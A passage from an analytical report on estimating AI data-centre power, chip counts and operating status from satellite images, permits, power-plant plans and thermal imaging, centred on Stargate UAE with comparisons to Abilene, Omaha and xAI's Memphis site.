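An estimate like this can distinguish a building of roughly 100 MW from one of roughly 20 MW, but it can't show whether the owner has exceeded an announced 100 MW by 20%.

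Ten buildings with the same design and the same chillers probably have the same error, so adding up their estimates may not make the campus total any more accurate. The range for a 1 GW campus would then still be 0.7 to 1.4 GW. If the ten buildings had unrelated errors, overestimates and underestimates would partly cancel out, and the error for the total would shrink from a factor of 1.4 to about 1.1.

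Extreme heat adds an error that is mostly in one direction. An air-cooled chiller can release heat only if its refrigerant is hotter than the outside air, so on a hotter day its compressor has to work harder and the chiller can remove less heat. For water at 20 °C, the thermodynamic minimum for this work is about 5 per cent of the heat moved when the outside air is at 35 °C, and 8.5 per cent at 45 °C. Real chillers need several times as much work, though the amount rises less steeply with temperature.

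Manufacturers commonly rate air-cooled chillers at 35 °C, and summer afternoons in Abu Dhabi are often above 40 °C. If chillers lose 15 per cent of their rated capacity in that heat, an owner who wants 100 MW of IT power on the hottest days has to install 71 chillers instead of 60. An analyst who counts 71 and uses the catalogue rating would then estimate 118 MW. The loss varies by model, and some owners choose models designed for hot climates, so the analyst would need to know the exact model to correct for it properly. Liquid-cooled chips can also tolerate warmer water than older servers, so the chillers don't have to cool the water as much.

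The same heat raises peak PUE. Abilene's peak PUE is already 1.43 with air-cooled chillers, and Abu Dhabi is hotter. If a Gulf building had a peak PUE of 1.5, 100 MW of IT power would need a supply of 150 MW instead of 140 MW.

Evaporative cooling would need less electricity but more water. According to Flatwater Free Press' *Data centers can guzzle serious water*, Google chooses between evaporative cooling and air-cooled chillers based on how much water is available. The Gulf states are short of fresh water, which favours air cooling, and humid coastal air makes evaporation less effective. Both factors suggest a Gulf campus would use chillers, but after the Fairwater mistake an analyst should see the chillers before choosing a model.

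### What is missing at Stargate UAE

Analysts can't yet apply this method to Stargate UAE, where Epoch AI still lists the cooling as unknown. Epoch's entry for the site relies on satellite images, company disclosures and chip availability, without the cooling model that it lists among its methods for Omaha and Abilene.

The images support the count of two buildings and the pace of construction. The capacity figures of 200 MW for those buildings and 1 GW for the full cluster are based largely on company statements.

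Epoch AI calculates its cost and computing capacity figures for Stargate UAE from the announced power, so they don't provide an independent check on it. It multiplies IT power by about $38 billion per gigawatt to estimate a cost of $37.9 billion, and it puts computing capacity at 2,021,000 H100-equivalents. If the announced 1 GW is facility power rather than IT power, both estimates would fall by about 30 per cent, assuming a peak PUE of 1.4.

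Floor area could provide a rough estimate of power capacity before the cooling equipment arrives. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, a 2026 paper, describes a machine-learning model that estimates unknown power capacities from features such as building area and climate. The researchers trained it on data centres of known capacity and found that capacity was closely related to area. But a model based on American sites may not be accurate for Abu Dhabi, and it could easily underestimate the capacity of buildings designed for newer AI servers, which use much more power per square metre.

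In the United States, permit documents can give an analyst the cooling type and capacity directly, sometimes before construction starts. The NDEE draft permit for Omaha lists the number of cooling towers, the flow through each cell, and 82 diesel generators with the maximum fuel use of each. For Abilene, Epoch AI had an air permit application with blueprints.

Permits can also mislead, because they often cover equipment that the owner has not installed. Google's 2023 construction permit for Omaha allowed 176 generators of the two main types, but the later draft permit covers only the 81 already in place. Images are therefore better evidence of what exists now, though permits are more useful for judging what the owner may build later.

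Without similar public permits in the Gulf, analysts lose much of the information about future construction and an independent way to test the cooling model. Company publications can supply part of what is missing. Two of the three sources that Epoch AI lists for Abilene are a developer's report and a contractor's project description. Gulf companies could publish similar detail, but they may choose not to. Commercial directories help little. Baxtel's *United Arab Emirates (UAE) Data Center Market* counts 52 facilities with 572 MW but, like Data Center Map, has restricted public access to their locations. Grid substations and on-site turbines can provide a second estimate of power.

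### Which chips, and how many

Once an analyst has an estimate of IT power, the number of chips follows from a third formula:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the parts of an AI server besides the AI chips, such as ordinary processors and memory. The IT overhead covers equipment outside the servers, such as network switches, and Epoch AI sets it at 1.14. For Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a server with 72 AI chips, multiplying the two overheads gives 1.74.

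Abilene is a good test because the chip type is public. Each chip in a GB200 server uses about 1.2 kilowatts, or 2.09 kilowatts with overheads. A building with 103 MW of IT power could therefore run about 49,000 chips, close to the 50,000 "GB200s" that Epoch AI gives for the first building. The name is ambiguous because one GB200 unit contains two of these chips, but Epoch AI finds that industry sources usually mean single chips when they give such numbers. The power figure supports that reading, because 50,000 two-chip units would need about 209 MW.

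The type of chip is usually unknown, so Epoch AI considers which chips the owner probably had when the building opened, allowing three months between sale and installation. It assumes Nvidia's B200 for a Microsoft site that opened by the second quarter of 2025, and a mix of two generations of Google's own chips for a Google site that opened in early 2026.

This assumption has an enormous effect on the result. All five existing or planned buildings at Omaha have 79 MW of IT power in Epoch AI's database, but the estimates of their computing capacity differ by a factor of ten:

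| Omaha building | Opening | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 304,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 401,000 |

Observers can't see this difference from cooling equipment, because a megawatt of heat looks the same whether it comes from old or new chips. An owner could also more than double a building's computing capacity by replacing its chips, without adding any chillers.

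For the 100 MW Gulf building, the two sources of uncertainty multiply. 100 MW supports about 127,000 H100-equivalents at the density Epoch AI assumes for the first phase of Stargate UAE, and about 221,000 at the density it assumes for the later phases. The power estimate could also be off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, which widens the range to between 90,000 and 310,000.

Heim and Pilz argued in 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because it is hard to tell from them how many chips there are, what type they are or how much power they consume. The Federation of American Scientists replied that images can still support broad estimates of capacity.

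The reply is strongest on power. At Abilene, estimates from images and documents fell within a fairly narrow range, and a later company figure agreed with the one Epoch AI had chosen. Heim and Pilz's point about consumption still holds, because the cooling model estimates how much power a building could use, not how much it does use. The Federation has no real answer from images on the type of chip. This matters because the number of chips and the amount of computing both depend on the type, as the Omaha case shows.

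The best evidence about chips comes from sales and export records, and American export controls have made some of the Gulf's purchases public. According to Epoch AI, reported export agreements suggest that G42, Oracle or both can acquire 100,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. Epoch's estimate of 253,000 H100-equivalents for the first 200 MW corresponds to about 100,000 chips of the type used at Abilene, so a year's allowance could fill the two buildings. That makes the estimate plausible, but the allowance doesn't show how many chips were delivered, and the chips could go to other data centres. G42's exemption from licensing until 2027 may also leave fewer public records of what it buys.

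## Checking the estimate against the power supply

All of a data centre's electricity comes through cables or from generators on the site. The capacity of this supply equipment gives a second estimate of a campus's size, with different errors from an estimate based on cooling units. The second estimate is usually an upper limit, because utilities and owners build spare capacity.

### Substations, lines and generators

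The number and size of a substation's transformers give a rough idea of how much power it can deliver, which an image rarely shows directly. Comparing the substation with a similar one of known capacity gives a better estimate.

Transmission lines are easier to work with, because the capacity of a circuit follows from a formula:

power = √3 × voltage × current

A 132-kilovolt (kV) circuit carrying 1,000 amperes delivers about 230 MW, and a 400 kV circuit carrying 2,000 amperes delivers about 1,390 MW. An analyst can count the circuits, since each has three conductors or bundles of conductors, and estimate the voltage from the height of the towers. The first phase of Stargate UAE needs 260 MW, slightly more than one such 132 kV circuit can carry. At a peak PUE of 1.3, the full 1 GW needs 1,300 MW, which one 400 kV circuit can carry. Grid companies normally add a spare circuit in case one fails,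 so the lines to a site can often carry at least twice what it uses.

For generators, the analyst multiplies the number of units by the capacity of each, which depends heavily on the model. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) describes gas turbines of 16, 34 and 57 MW that data-centre owners use. Twelve turbines could therefore supply between 192 and 684 MW.

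### The xAI site in Memphis

xAI's Colossus site shows how this works when a utility publishes its plans. In July 2024 Memphis Light, Gas and Water marked two substations on a Google Earth image, an existing one of 8 MW and a future one of 150 MW. An image from October 2025 shows a third substation about as large as the second. The Federation of American Scientists inferred that the third could also provide about 150 MW.

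In May 2025 the utility said xAI was receiving 150 MW, with 8 MW coming through the old substation and 142 MW through the new one. xAI had asked for another 150 MW, and the utility was building a substation to supply it. Together, the two amounts equal the site's published capacity of 300 MW, which is well inside Epoch AI's wide cooling-based range.

This test is weaker than it appears. The utility announced the extra 150 MW five months before the date of the image, so the figure was already public when the Federation made its estimate. The estimate also relied on the utility's label for the second substation. That label may have described xAI's total supply, since 8 and 142 add up to 150, and transformers can often carry more than a customer has contracted for. The published capacity of 300 MW may also come from the utility's figures.

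xAI also had gas turbines on the site. Its permits covered 15, but photographs from a specially commissioned flight showed 35 in the spring of 2025. Residents complained, and xAI began to remove the extra turbines. In July it received approval for 15 permanent ones, and the October satellite image shows 12.

If all 35 turbines were the 16 MW model that Pandey and colleagues associate with xAI, they could have supplied 560 MW, and the remaining 12 could supply 192 MW. xAI needed far less than 560 MW to make up for a late grid connection. A site using 300 MW with only 150 MW from the grid would need about ten of these turbines. The count may also have missed some equipment, since Pandey and colleagues report that xAI used 34 truck-mounted systems with gas engines, which look different from turbines.

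Adding the 192 MW to the 300 MW from the grid gives 492 MW, but this probably overstates what the site uses, because owners can keep turbines as backup once the grid connection is ready. The image supports the Federation's conclusion that xAI was within its limit on the number of turbines, but it can't show how many were running.

### What carries over to the Gulf

Counting turbines works as well in the Gulf as elsewhere, except that heat reduces their output. Substations are harder to assess because they may be indoors and their cables underground. Analysts also have no public permit to check the turbine count against and are unlikely to charter a plane to photograph a site in Abu Dhabi, so they have to buy a satellite image.

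Tenders can provide some of the kinds of information that the Memphis utility published. In Saudi Arabia, they often give a substation's location and voltage. The page carrying MEED's *Abu Dhabi moves ahead with AI power plants* (2024) also lists recent Saudi contracts, including a 132 kV substation for the Expo 2030 site in Riyadh. A similar contract for a data centre would reveal its grid connection before construction began, if the tender named the customer.

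### How Abu Dhabi plans to power the campus

The official announcement of the campus, *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (mohamedbinzayed.ae, 2025), lists nuclear, solar and gas power but not how much each would supply. Earlier utility plans give more detail. In September 2024, eight months before the unveiling, *Abu Dhabi plans 5GW gas-fired projects* (Aguinaldo, 2024) reported plans for about 5,000 MW of gas plants, mainly to support the UAE's AI strategy. Sources named two locations, Dhafra and Al-Nouf. An analyst who followed power tenders could have expected something on the scale of the campus well before the announcement.

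| Plant | Capacity | Expected | Link to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Dhafra, gas | 1 GW | May 2027 | Owner says it will power data centres |
| Masdar, solar with batteries | 5.2 GW of panels, 19 GWh of storage | 2027 | Owner says it will also power AI data centres |
| Al-Nouf, gas | 3.3 GW | Not announced | Location named in the 2024 AI power plans |
| Taweelah C, gas | 2.6 GW | Third quarter of 2028, as of 2024 | None; general supply |

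According to MEED, the Al Dhafra gas plant is designed to back up the solar plant that Masdar, Abu Dhabi's renewable energy company, is building to deliver 1 GW around the clock. Together they therefore provide about 1 GW of guaranteed power, not 2 GW. At a peak PUE of 1.3, 1 GW of supply supports about 770 MW of IT power. If Stargate UAE had no other source, its advertised 1 GW would have to be facility power. But the grid could easily provide the extra 300 MW needed for 1 GW of IT power, so the power plans don't show which of the two the advertised figure refers to.

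Banks have continued to fund the project since the war began. Nagraj (2026), in *Masdar secures funding for $6.1bn 'round-the-clock' clean energy project*, reported in July that Masdar had raised $5 billion from 13 banks. Progress on the solar plant should be easy to follow in free satellite images because the plant is so large. At 220 watts per square metre, 5.2 GW of panels cover about 24 square kilometres even without gaps between the rows, which is nearly the area of the whole campus.

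The campus may also have a power plant on site. Mordi, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes four Ansaldo gas turbines of 340 MW each at Stargate UAE. The state-controlled utility TAQA ordered four Ansaldo turbines of the same family for Al Dhafra, according to *Ansaldo Energia Supplies AE94.3A Turbines, Generators for Al Dhafra Plant* (Cook, 2025). The matching manufacturer, turbine family and number of units suggest that both sources describe the same plant, but Mordi's account is second-hand and neither TAQA nor G42 has confirmed the link.

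The capacities are also consistent. Four 340 MW turbines have a combined rating of 1,360 MW, while Mordi expects about 1 GW in desert heat. Manufacturers rate gas turbines at 15 °C. Hotter air is thinner, which typically reduces output by about 0.6 per cent for each degree above that. At 45 °C the four turbines would produce roughly 1,115 MW, leaving a small reserve above 1 GW.

A power plant beside the campus would not necessarily belong to it. TAQA has agreed to sell Al Dhafra's output for 24 years to Emirates Water and Electricity Company (EWEC), the state company that buys Abu Dhabi's power, according to a joint statement on Zawya. The plant's electricity will therefore go into the common supply. Abu Dhabi also offers "self-supply" licences for plants that serve their owner, according to Chambers' legal guide *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026). MEED's *Abu Dhabi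 balances AI and net zero with $9.8bn infra spend* reports that a quarter of the $9.8 billion programme for Abu Dhabi's AI power is for the grid.

The gas plant and the solar project are both due in 2027, according to the energy newsletter MEES, but Epoch AI projected the first 200 MW of the campus for December 2026. If the buildings open on time, they will have to run on existing grid capacity or temporary generators, so an idle Al Dhafra plant this winter would not show that the campus is idle.

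The nuclear share will almost certainly also come through the grid, from Barakah, the country's only nuclear plant. Barakah was supplying homes and factories before the campus existed, so its output provides no evidence about the campus.

### Power for the Saudi sites

The Saudi plans are harder to check. In 2025, DataVolt and NEOM, the state developer behind Oxagon, presented their campus there as a net-zero project, which points to solar and wind power, but a solar farm can also feed a shared grid. No well-documented link connects Humain's Riyadh data centre or its planned 6 GW campus to any particular power plant.

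Saudi Arabia is building enough generating capacity. Acwa, a Saudi power developer, signed a contract in April 2026 for a 2.3 GW gas plant at Rabigh. EnterpriseAM lists a 3 GW expansion at Qurayyah and four plants at Rumah and Nairyah with a combined 7.2 GW. Together these come to 12.5 GW. Acwa sells Rabigh's output to the Saudi Power Procurement Company, a state buyer, which also has contracts with the Qurayyah expansion and the two newest Rumah and Nairyah plants.

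To reach its target of 1.9 GW by 2030, Humain would need about 2.5 GW of supply at a peak PUE of 1.3, a fifth of the new gas capacity. The kingdom could meet that demand without building a plant near any of the data centres. The gas plants therefore show that the target is feasible, but they are little help in judging whether Humain is on course to reach it.

### Finding one customer in a national grid

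A power plant that serves only one site is strong evidence of the site's size. In Shackelford County, Texas, for example, an on-site gas microgrid will power a campus for OpenAI, according to Epoch AI. Many large sites have no such plant. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that the first data centre to pass 1 GW, in March 2026, ran on grid power, so an analyst would not have found a gigawatt of turbines beside it.

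The capacity of a nearby power plant can also be a poor guide to a data centre's demand. MEED's *EtihadWE reserves turbines for 2.6GW Ajman plant* (2026) describes a future gas plant in the same emirate as Khazna's 100 MW data centre. Even with a peak PUE of 1.4, the data centre needs only 140 MW, about one-nineteenth of the plant's 2.6 GW, so the plant is clearly meant to supply the wider region.

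When a campus has no dedicated power plant, the remaining option is to look for its demand in national electricity figures. Whether this works depends on how large the campus is relative to the rest of the grid. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie, cited by Chambers, estimates that the UAE used 173 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, an average of 19.7 GW. Peak demand is much higher because of air conditioning, and reached a record 33.7 GW on 4 August 2026, according to the government portal u.ae. The table assumes a peak PUE of 1.3 and full load.

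| IT power | Supply needed | Share of average demand | Share of peak demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 MW | 260 MW | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| 1 GW | 1.3 GW | 6.6% | 3.9% |
| 5 GW | 6.5 GW | 33% | 19% |

The widely quoted figure of a quarter of current electricity demand is a share of average demand. It is consistent with a 5 GW campus if 5 GW is the total facility power, or if it is the IT power alone and the campus runs at about 77 per cent of capacity.

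The first 200 MW would be too small to pick out in the national figures. Peak demand rose by about 690 MW between 2025 and 2026, so 260 MW is less than two-fifths of one year's growth, and a slightly hotter August could add as much. The country has 48.3 GW of installed capacity, 14.6 GW more than the record peak. Some of that capacity is solar and unavailable at night, but the grid could probably supply the first phase without a new plant.

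A full 5 GW campus would be hard to miss in the capacity plans that EWEC publishes. EWEC says they specify the type, size, timing and location of new plants. In 2023, before the campus, the company expected its peak demand to rise from 16.4 GW in 2022 to 24.3 GW in 2030, MEES reported. A further 6.5 GW would nearly double that growth. Comparing successive editions of the forecast is therefore a better test than looking at any one new plant, although industry, housing and exports to the northern emirates also change the totals.

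Abu Dhabi chose a team for the Al-Nouf plant in June, according to MEED's *Abu Dhabi selects team for 3.3GW Al-Nouf IPP* (2026). Together with Al Dhafra, Al-Nouf would provide 4.3 GW of the 5 GW of gas power planned in 2024. That supports the view that Abu Dhabi is still preparing for very large AI demand, but Al-Nouf could just as well serve other customers. Enerdata's *2.6 GW Taweelah C gas-fired power project (UAE) reaches financial close* (2026) reported in November that Taweelah C had secured its financing, but this is not evidence for the campus because planners had listed that plant separately from the AI projects.

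Demand forecasts can also mislead in the other direction. Wood Mackenzie expected all the data centres in the UAE to use just over 6 TWh in 2030, but Stargate UAE alone would use about 8 TWh a year if its full 1 GW ran at 70 per cent of capacity. IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power Than the Country Forecast* (2026), a commercial newswire item, notes the same mismatch and attributes it to a forecast based on ordinary rented data centres. Whatever the reason, the low forecast is poor evidence that the campus won't be built.

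Fuel use follows the same pattern. If efficient gas plants supplied all the power, a 5 GW campus running at 70 per cent would burn roughly 18 million cubic metres of gas a day, almost twice the initial output of Ruwais Diyab, a large Emirati gas development. MEED reported that Ruwais Diyab will produce about 10 million cubic metres of raw gas a day from 2029. The first phase of the campus would burn about 0.7 million cubic metres a day, too little to identify in national statistics. Solar and nuclear power would reduce both figures for the campus, and electricity imports could hide part of the rest. The regional grid's link to the UAE should reach about 3.5 GW by early 2027, according to Chambers.

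### Measuring a power plant from space

Satellites can also measure signs of a power plant's output. Burning gas produces nitrogen oxides, and the European satellite Sentinel-5P maps one of them, nitrogen dioxide, every day. Researchers can combine these maps with wind data to estimate how much a plant emits. *Pinpointing nitrogen oxide emissions from space* (Beirle et al., 2019) applied this method to power plants around Riyadh and put the smallest detectable source at about 0.11 kilograms of nitrogen oxides per second, or 0.03 in ideal conditions.

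Emissions from modern gas turbines are close to that limit. An open-cycle plant producing 1 GW at 40 per cent efficiency burns 2.5 gigajoules of gas per second. With typical low-emission burners, which release about 40 grams of nitrogen oxides per gigajoule, it emits 0.1 kilograms per second. Researchers could probably detect that over a clear desert by averaging many months of data. A plant supplying only the 260 MW for the first phase would emit 0.026 kilograms per second, too little to detect even in ideal conditions. Burners' emission rates also differ by a factor of two or more, so an analyst who doesn't know the model can't convert emissions into megawatts very accurately.

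Heat is a cruder measure. Exhaust stacks are very hot but only a few metres wide, so each fills well under 1 per cent of a 100-metre Landsat pixel. Thermal images can help to show whether a plant is running, but they are much less useful for estimating its output, especially at an inland plant that releases no warm water into the sea.

Both methods work less well at Al Dhafra because of when the satellites pass over. Sentinel-5P passes in the early afternoon and Landsat usually in the morning, when the solar plant should be producing plenty of power. A gas plant that backs up solar power is least likely to be running at those times, even if the campus is working at full capacity.

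Even a perfect measurement of a plant's output cannot show which customers use the electricity once it enters a shared grid. That takes measurements inside the grid, which the operator has. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how the utility Dominion Energy investigated an oscillation of about 14.7 cycles per second in Northern Virginia and traced it to a single data-centre campus, one of several served by the same substations. EWEC and the Abu Dhabi grid company could presumably do the same, and their meters would give the campus's consumption directly.

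## Telling whether a site is running

Counting chillers or transformers shows how much power a building could use, but not whether it is using any. Ordinary satellite pictures don't help much either, because a finished hall looks much the same before and after the servers start up. The Federation of American Scientists adds that outsiders can get old images much more easily than new ones, which helps an analyst reconstruct a building's history but not find out what was happening there last week. Cars in the car park show only that there are staff on site, who could be installing servers, testing pumps or running a model.

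Optical images can at least set the earliest date a building could have been running at full power, because servers can't run for long without cooling. If half the chillers are missing in a picture from 1 December, the building was not running at full power in November, even if the owner announced that it was. If all the chillers are in place, the announcement may be true, but the analyst needs another kind of evidence to confirm it.

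### How thermal imaging works

A surface gives off more infrared radiation as it gets warmer, so software can convert a thermal camera's measurements into estimated surface temperatures.

Landsat, the best-known free source, records surface temperatures only every 16 days, according to *HeatMat* (2026), a paper on simulating city heat. Landsat 8's thermal files have 30-metre pixels, but these are resampled from 100-metre measurements and contain no extra detail, according to *The use of spectral indices in environmental monitoring of smouldering coal-waste dumps* (2026).

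The British company SatVu sells thermal images at 3.5-metre resolution from its HotSat satellites. Its chief executive, Anthony Baker, told The National (2026) that the cameras were 30 times more powerful than Landsat's, which is about the ratio of the pixel widths. The Ajman site covers 100,000 square metres, or ten Landsat pixels and about 8,000 HotSat pixels.

That difference matters because the warm parts of a data centre are small. Suppose a building has 60 chillers, each with a 30-square-metre top that is 12 °C warmer than its surroundings. The tops cover 1,800 square metres, less than 2 per cent of the site. Averaged over ten Landsat pixels, they raise the temperature by about 0.2 °C, which is less than the ordinary differences between concrete, gravel and sand. In a HotSat image, each chiller covers two or three pixels, so a row of them should appear as a warm strip.

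The infrared band affects the result too. Surfaces at everyday temperatures emit most strongly at wavelengths of around 10 micrometres, in the long-wave band that Landsat uses. HotSat-1 had a mid-wave camera, according to ESA, the European Space Agency. HotSat-2 also works in the mid-wave band, from 3.7 to 5 micrometres, according to Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*

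A telescope of a given size can resolve detail about 2.5 times finer in the mid-wave infrared, at 4 micrometres, than in the long-wave infrared, at 10. For a surface near 27 °C, mid-wave emission rises by about 3.6 per cent per degree, compared with 1.6 per cent in the long-wave band, so warm equipment stands out more. But sunlight also contains mid-wave infrared, and by day a shiny roof can reflect enough of it to look warmer than it is.

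Exact temperatures are harder to get. Teague and colleagues point out that measuring the absolute temperature of the sea surface takes paired long-wave channels. Buildings add another difficulty, because bare metal emits much less infrared than painted steel or sand at the same temperature. *HeatMat* compared a simulation of a Detroit district with a Landsat image and found the same pattern of warm and cool areas but a shift in the absolute values, which it attributed to missing corrections in the image. Comparing one row of chillers with an identical row in the same image is safer than relying on either row's estimated temperature.

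### The desert heat budget

A 100 MW building with a peak PUE of 1.4 releases 140 MW of heat at full load. If it covers 100,000 square metres, this works out at:

140,000,000 watts ÷ 100,000 square metres = 1,400 watts per square metre

Around midday in summer, the Gulf sun delivers about 1,000 watts per square metre, of which pale desert ground absorbs perhaps 650. The building gives off about twice as much heat as the same area of desert absorbs, but the campus as a whole gives off less than the same area of desert absorbs.

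| Source of heat | Area | Watts per square metre |
|---|---|---|
| One building releasing 140 MW | 100,000 m² | 1,400 |
| Midday sun absorbed by desert | Any | About 650 |
| Full campus releasing 5 GW | 26 km² | 190 |
| First phase of the campus releasing 260 MW | 26 km² | 10 |

The campus average is low because most of a campus is open ground. At Abilene, the main buildings cover 0.36 of 3.5 square kilometres, according to Epoch AI. If the Abu Dhabi campus had the same proportions, its 5 GW would come to about 1,900 watts per square metre of building. An analyst should therefore look at the temperature of individual buildings rather than the site average.

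A thermal camera would miss most of even the 1,400 watts. A surface at 40 °C radiates about 545 watts per square metre, and to radiate another 1,400 it would have to reach about 157 °C. Data-centre roofs stay far cooler than that because fans blow the heat away. If the air warms by 12 °C as it passes through the chillers, removing 140 MW takes about 10,000 cubic metres of air per second. Air is nearly transparent at the wavelengths thermal satellites use, so the camera mostly records the fans and casings beneath the warm plume, which are roughly as warm as the air flowing past them.

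A working chiller can be hard to pick out in a daytime thermal image because bare sand in full sun can be hotter than the chiller's exhaust, which is at about 55 °C when the air is at 43 °C. A pale roof also absorbs less sunlight than sand does, so a new building may look like a cool patch whether or not its servers are on.

Warming from sunlight can easily be mistaken for waste heat, as a dispute over a study of 6,000 data centres shows. Researchers led by the University of Cambridge used NASA surface temperatures from 2004 to 2024 and found that the areas around the sites had warmed by about 2 °C on average, with effects up to 10 kilometres away, Fortune (2026) reported. The Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, noted that the analysis implicitly attributes the warming to waste heat. The blogger Andy Masley objected that the satellites were almost certainly measuring sunlit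 building surfaces, and that a supermarket's surfaces would warm just as much.

The heat budget supports Masley on the distant effects. The heat from a 100 MW data centre, spread over a circle 10 kilometres in radius, comes to about 0.3 watts per square metre, far too little to warm the ground noticeably.

Thermal images taken at night avoid the misleading effects of sunlight. Bare desert cools quickly after sunset, often to below the air temperature, while the exhaust side of a working chiller stays warmer than the air. With the air at 30 °C, for example, the sand might be at 25 °C and the chiller's exhaust side at 42 °C, a difference of 17 °C. Using day and night images together also makes anomalies easier to identify, according to *Optimizing Urban Critical Green Space Development Using Machine Learning* (2025).

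HotSat-2 passes over the Gulf at about noon and midnight local time, based on the equator crossing times in the World Meteorological Organization's database entry *HOTSAT-2*. Midnight is a good time for thermal images, but just before dawn would be better, because concrete and water tanks would have released more of the day's heat. NASA's MODIS instrument also takes a late-evening image, but its thermal pixels are a kilometre wide.

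### Why heat doesn't convert into megawatts

The heat a chiller removes depends on the airflow and how much the air warms. Suppose a chiller removing 2 MW warms the air by 12 °C. If the load falls to 1 MW and the fans slow to half speed, the air still warms by 12 °C and the chiller looks the same from above. If the fans stay at full speed, the air warms by only 6 °C. A thermal image doesn't show the fan speed, so one temperature can correspond to very different loads.

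Counting warm chillers can give an upper limit on IT power. If 30 of 60 chillers are warm and each can remove 2 MW, the building is releasing at most 60 MW through them. With a cooling overhead of 1.2, that is at most 50 MW of IT power. The true figure could be much lower, since operators often spread a light load across many chillers.

Heat from transformers is similarly ambiguous, because their cores give off some heat whenever they are connected to the grid, even if the servers are using hardly any power. A warm transformer therefore shows only that the supply is on, which may happen weeks before computing starts.

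### The Rockdale image

SatVu's main example of a data centre is a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. SatVu (2025) released a thermal image of the mine in December 2025 without naming its owner. The Space.com article *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* noted that Rockdale is home to the Riot Platforms mine, which it described as the largest in the country and as consuming 700 MW.

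According to SatVu, the image shows distinct heat from rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards, and which parts of the site were active or dormant. That is plausible, since a partly active site lets an analyst compare working equipment with idle equipment of the same type. But SatVu gave no estimate in megawatts. It also did not compare the image with the mine's electricity records, so readers can't judge how closely the heat followed the load, or whether the parts SatVu called dormant were off.

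SatVu also described the image as showing "near-real-time" activity, although it was about two years old. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* confirmed that the image came from HotSat-1, which worked only from June to December 2023, according to ESA's *Announcement of Opportunity for HotSat-1*.

In January 2026, SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) offered investors continuous monitoring "regardless of weather", a service SatVu could not yet provide because it had no working satellite in orbit. Thick cloud also blocks thermal infrared, though this matters less in the Gulf than in most places. The same page gives the area of one image as 16 square kilometres, so covering the whole UAE-US AI Campus would take at least two images, but one would be enough for the first two buildings.

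### What HotSat-2 has delivered

HotSat-2 went into orbit on 30 March 2026. In May, SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) presented images of refineries in Cuba and India and a gas-export plant in Australia. The satellite was still being commissioned when SatVu took them, according to its builder, SSTL. It was in commercial operation by the end of June, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026).

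The Cuban image is the best evidence that the method works. SatVu took it on 25 April, two days before the government announced the refinery's first products from domestic crude oil. SatVu only had to judge that the refinery was on, and the announcement supported that judgement. The Australian example is weaker. SatVu said that a night image showed the Gorgon plant "running at 50% operational capacity" but did not explain how it got that figure. Gorgon has three production lines, so counting the active ones would give a third or two-thirds, not half.

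All three sites are also much easier targets than a data centre, because refineries and gas plants have furnaces and flares that are hundreds of degrees hotter than a chiller. SatVu's earlier work in the Gulf also involved an easier target. According to The National, HotSat-1 images of the Al Zour refinery in Kuwait in 2023 showed that activity had fallen after a fire and that a flare was still burning two weeks later.

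A single satellite can't provide the continuous monitoring that SatVu advertises. On 7 December 2026, SatNews' *SatVu Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as Thermal Demand Rises* (2026) reported the first images from a second working satellite. One image appears to show Ras Laffan, a gas complex in Qatar, so SatVu is still publishing at least some images of the Gulf. SatVu eventually wants enough satellites for 20 passes a day. Its competitor Hydrosat (2026) has announced a thermal constellation that would image each place daily.

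### A thermal test at Abilene

The clearest published thermal test on an AI data centre used a drone. In December 2025, *Vulcan Weekly Research*, a newsletter from SynMax, which sells energy data, presented thermal images of the first two buildings at Abilene. All the cooling modules in view were warm and at a similar temperature. SynMax called this "definitive evidence of live AI workloads".

The images are good evidence that both buildings were releasing heat across all their visible cooling equipment. The claim about AI workloads goes too far, because engineers commonly test a data centre's cooling before it opens with load banks, which are large electric heaters. A chiller gives off the same heat whether the source is a heater or a server. SynMax itself expected the next two buildings to show partial or intermittent heat during testing.

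SynMax also knew beforehand that the site was running. Crusoe, the site's developer, had said that the facility became operational on 30 September 2025, and another data company had put the start at 31 July. The test would have been more convincing if the analysts had not known which buildings were running, or had included a finished building that was switched off.

Abilene would be a good place to test HotSat-2 too. It has hot summers and air-cooled chillers, and Oracle has said how much capacity is in use there. Comparing several night images with each building's opening date would show how often the images correctly indicate whether a building is running. The Federation of American Scientists lists thermal imaging of working data centres as a topic for future research and expects useful details to be visible at 3.5-metre resolution.

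### Which signs an outsider can get in the Gulf

| Sign | What it can show | Availability for Gulf sites |
|---|---|---|
| Recent optical image | Whether the cooling equipment is complete | On sale in principle, but restricted since the war began |
| Landsat thermal image | Strong heat over a large area | Free, but too coarse for chillers |
| HotSat night image | Which chillers are warm | On sale since June 2026 |
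| Drone thermal image | Heat from individual cooling modules | Only with official permission |
| Company notice | A claimed opening date | Public, but often wrong |
| Chip deliveries | Whether there could be anything to run | Mostly private |

Drone flights, the method that worked at Abilene, are the hardest to repeat. Flying a drone in the UAE requires official permission, which the authorities are unlikely to give for a site that Iran has threatened to destroy. Heat from the substation may not help much either if the equipment is indoors, as it often is in the region.

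Company notices can come too early or too late. Khazna announced the steelwork at Ajman months too early. The two dates for Abilene suggest that the developer's announcement may have come two months after the start. A notice is more useful if it names a building, a capacity and a customer, because the customer can contradict it.

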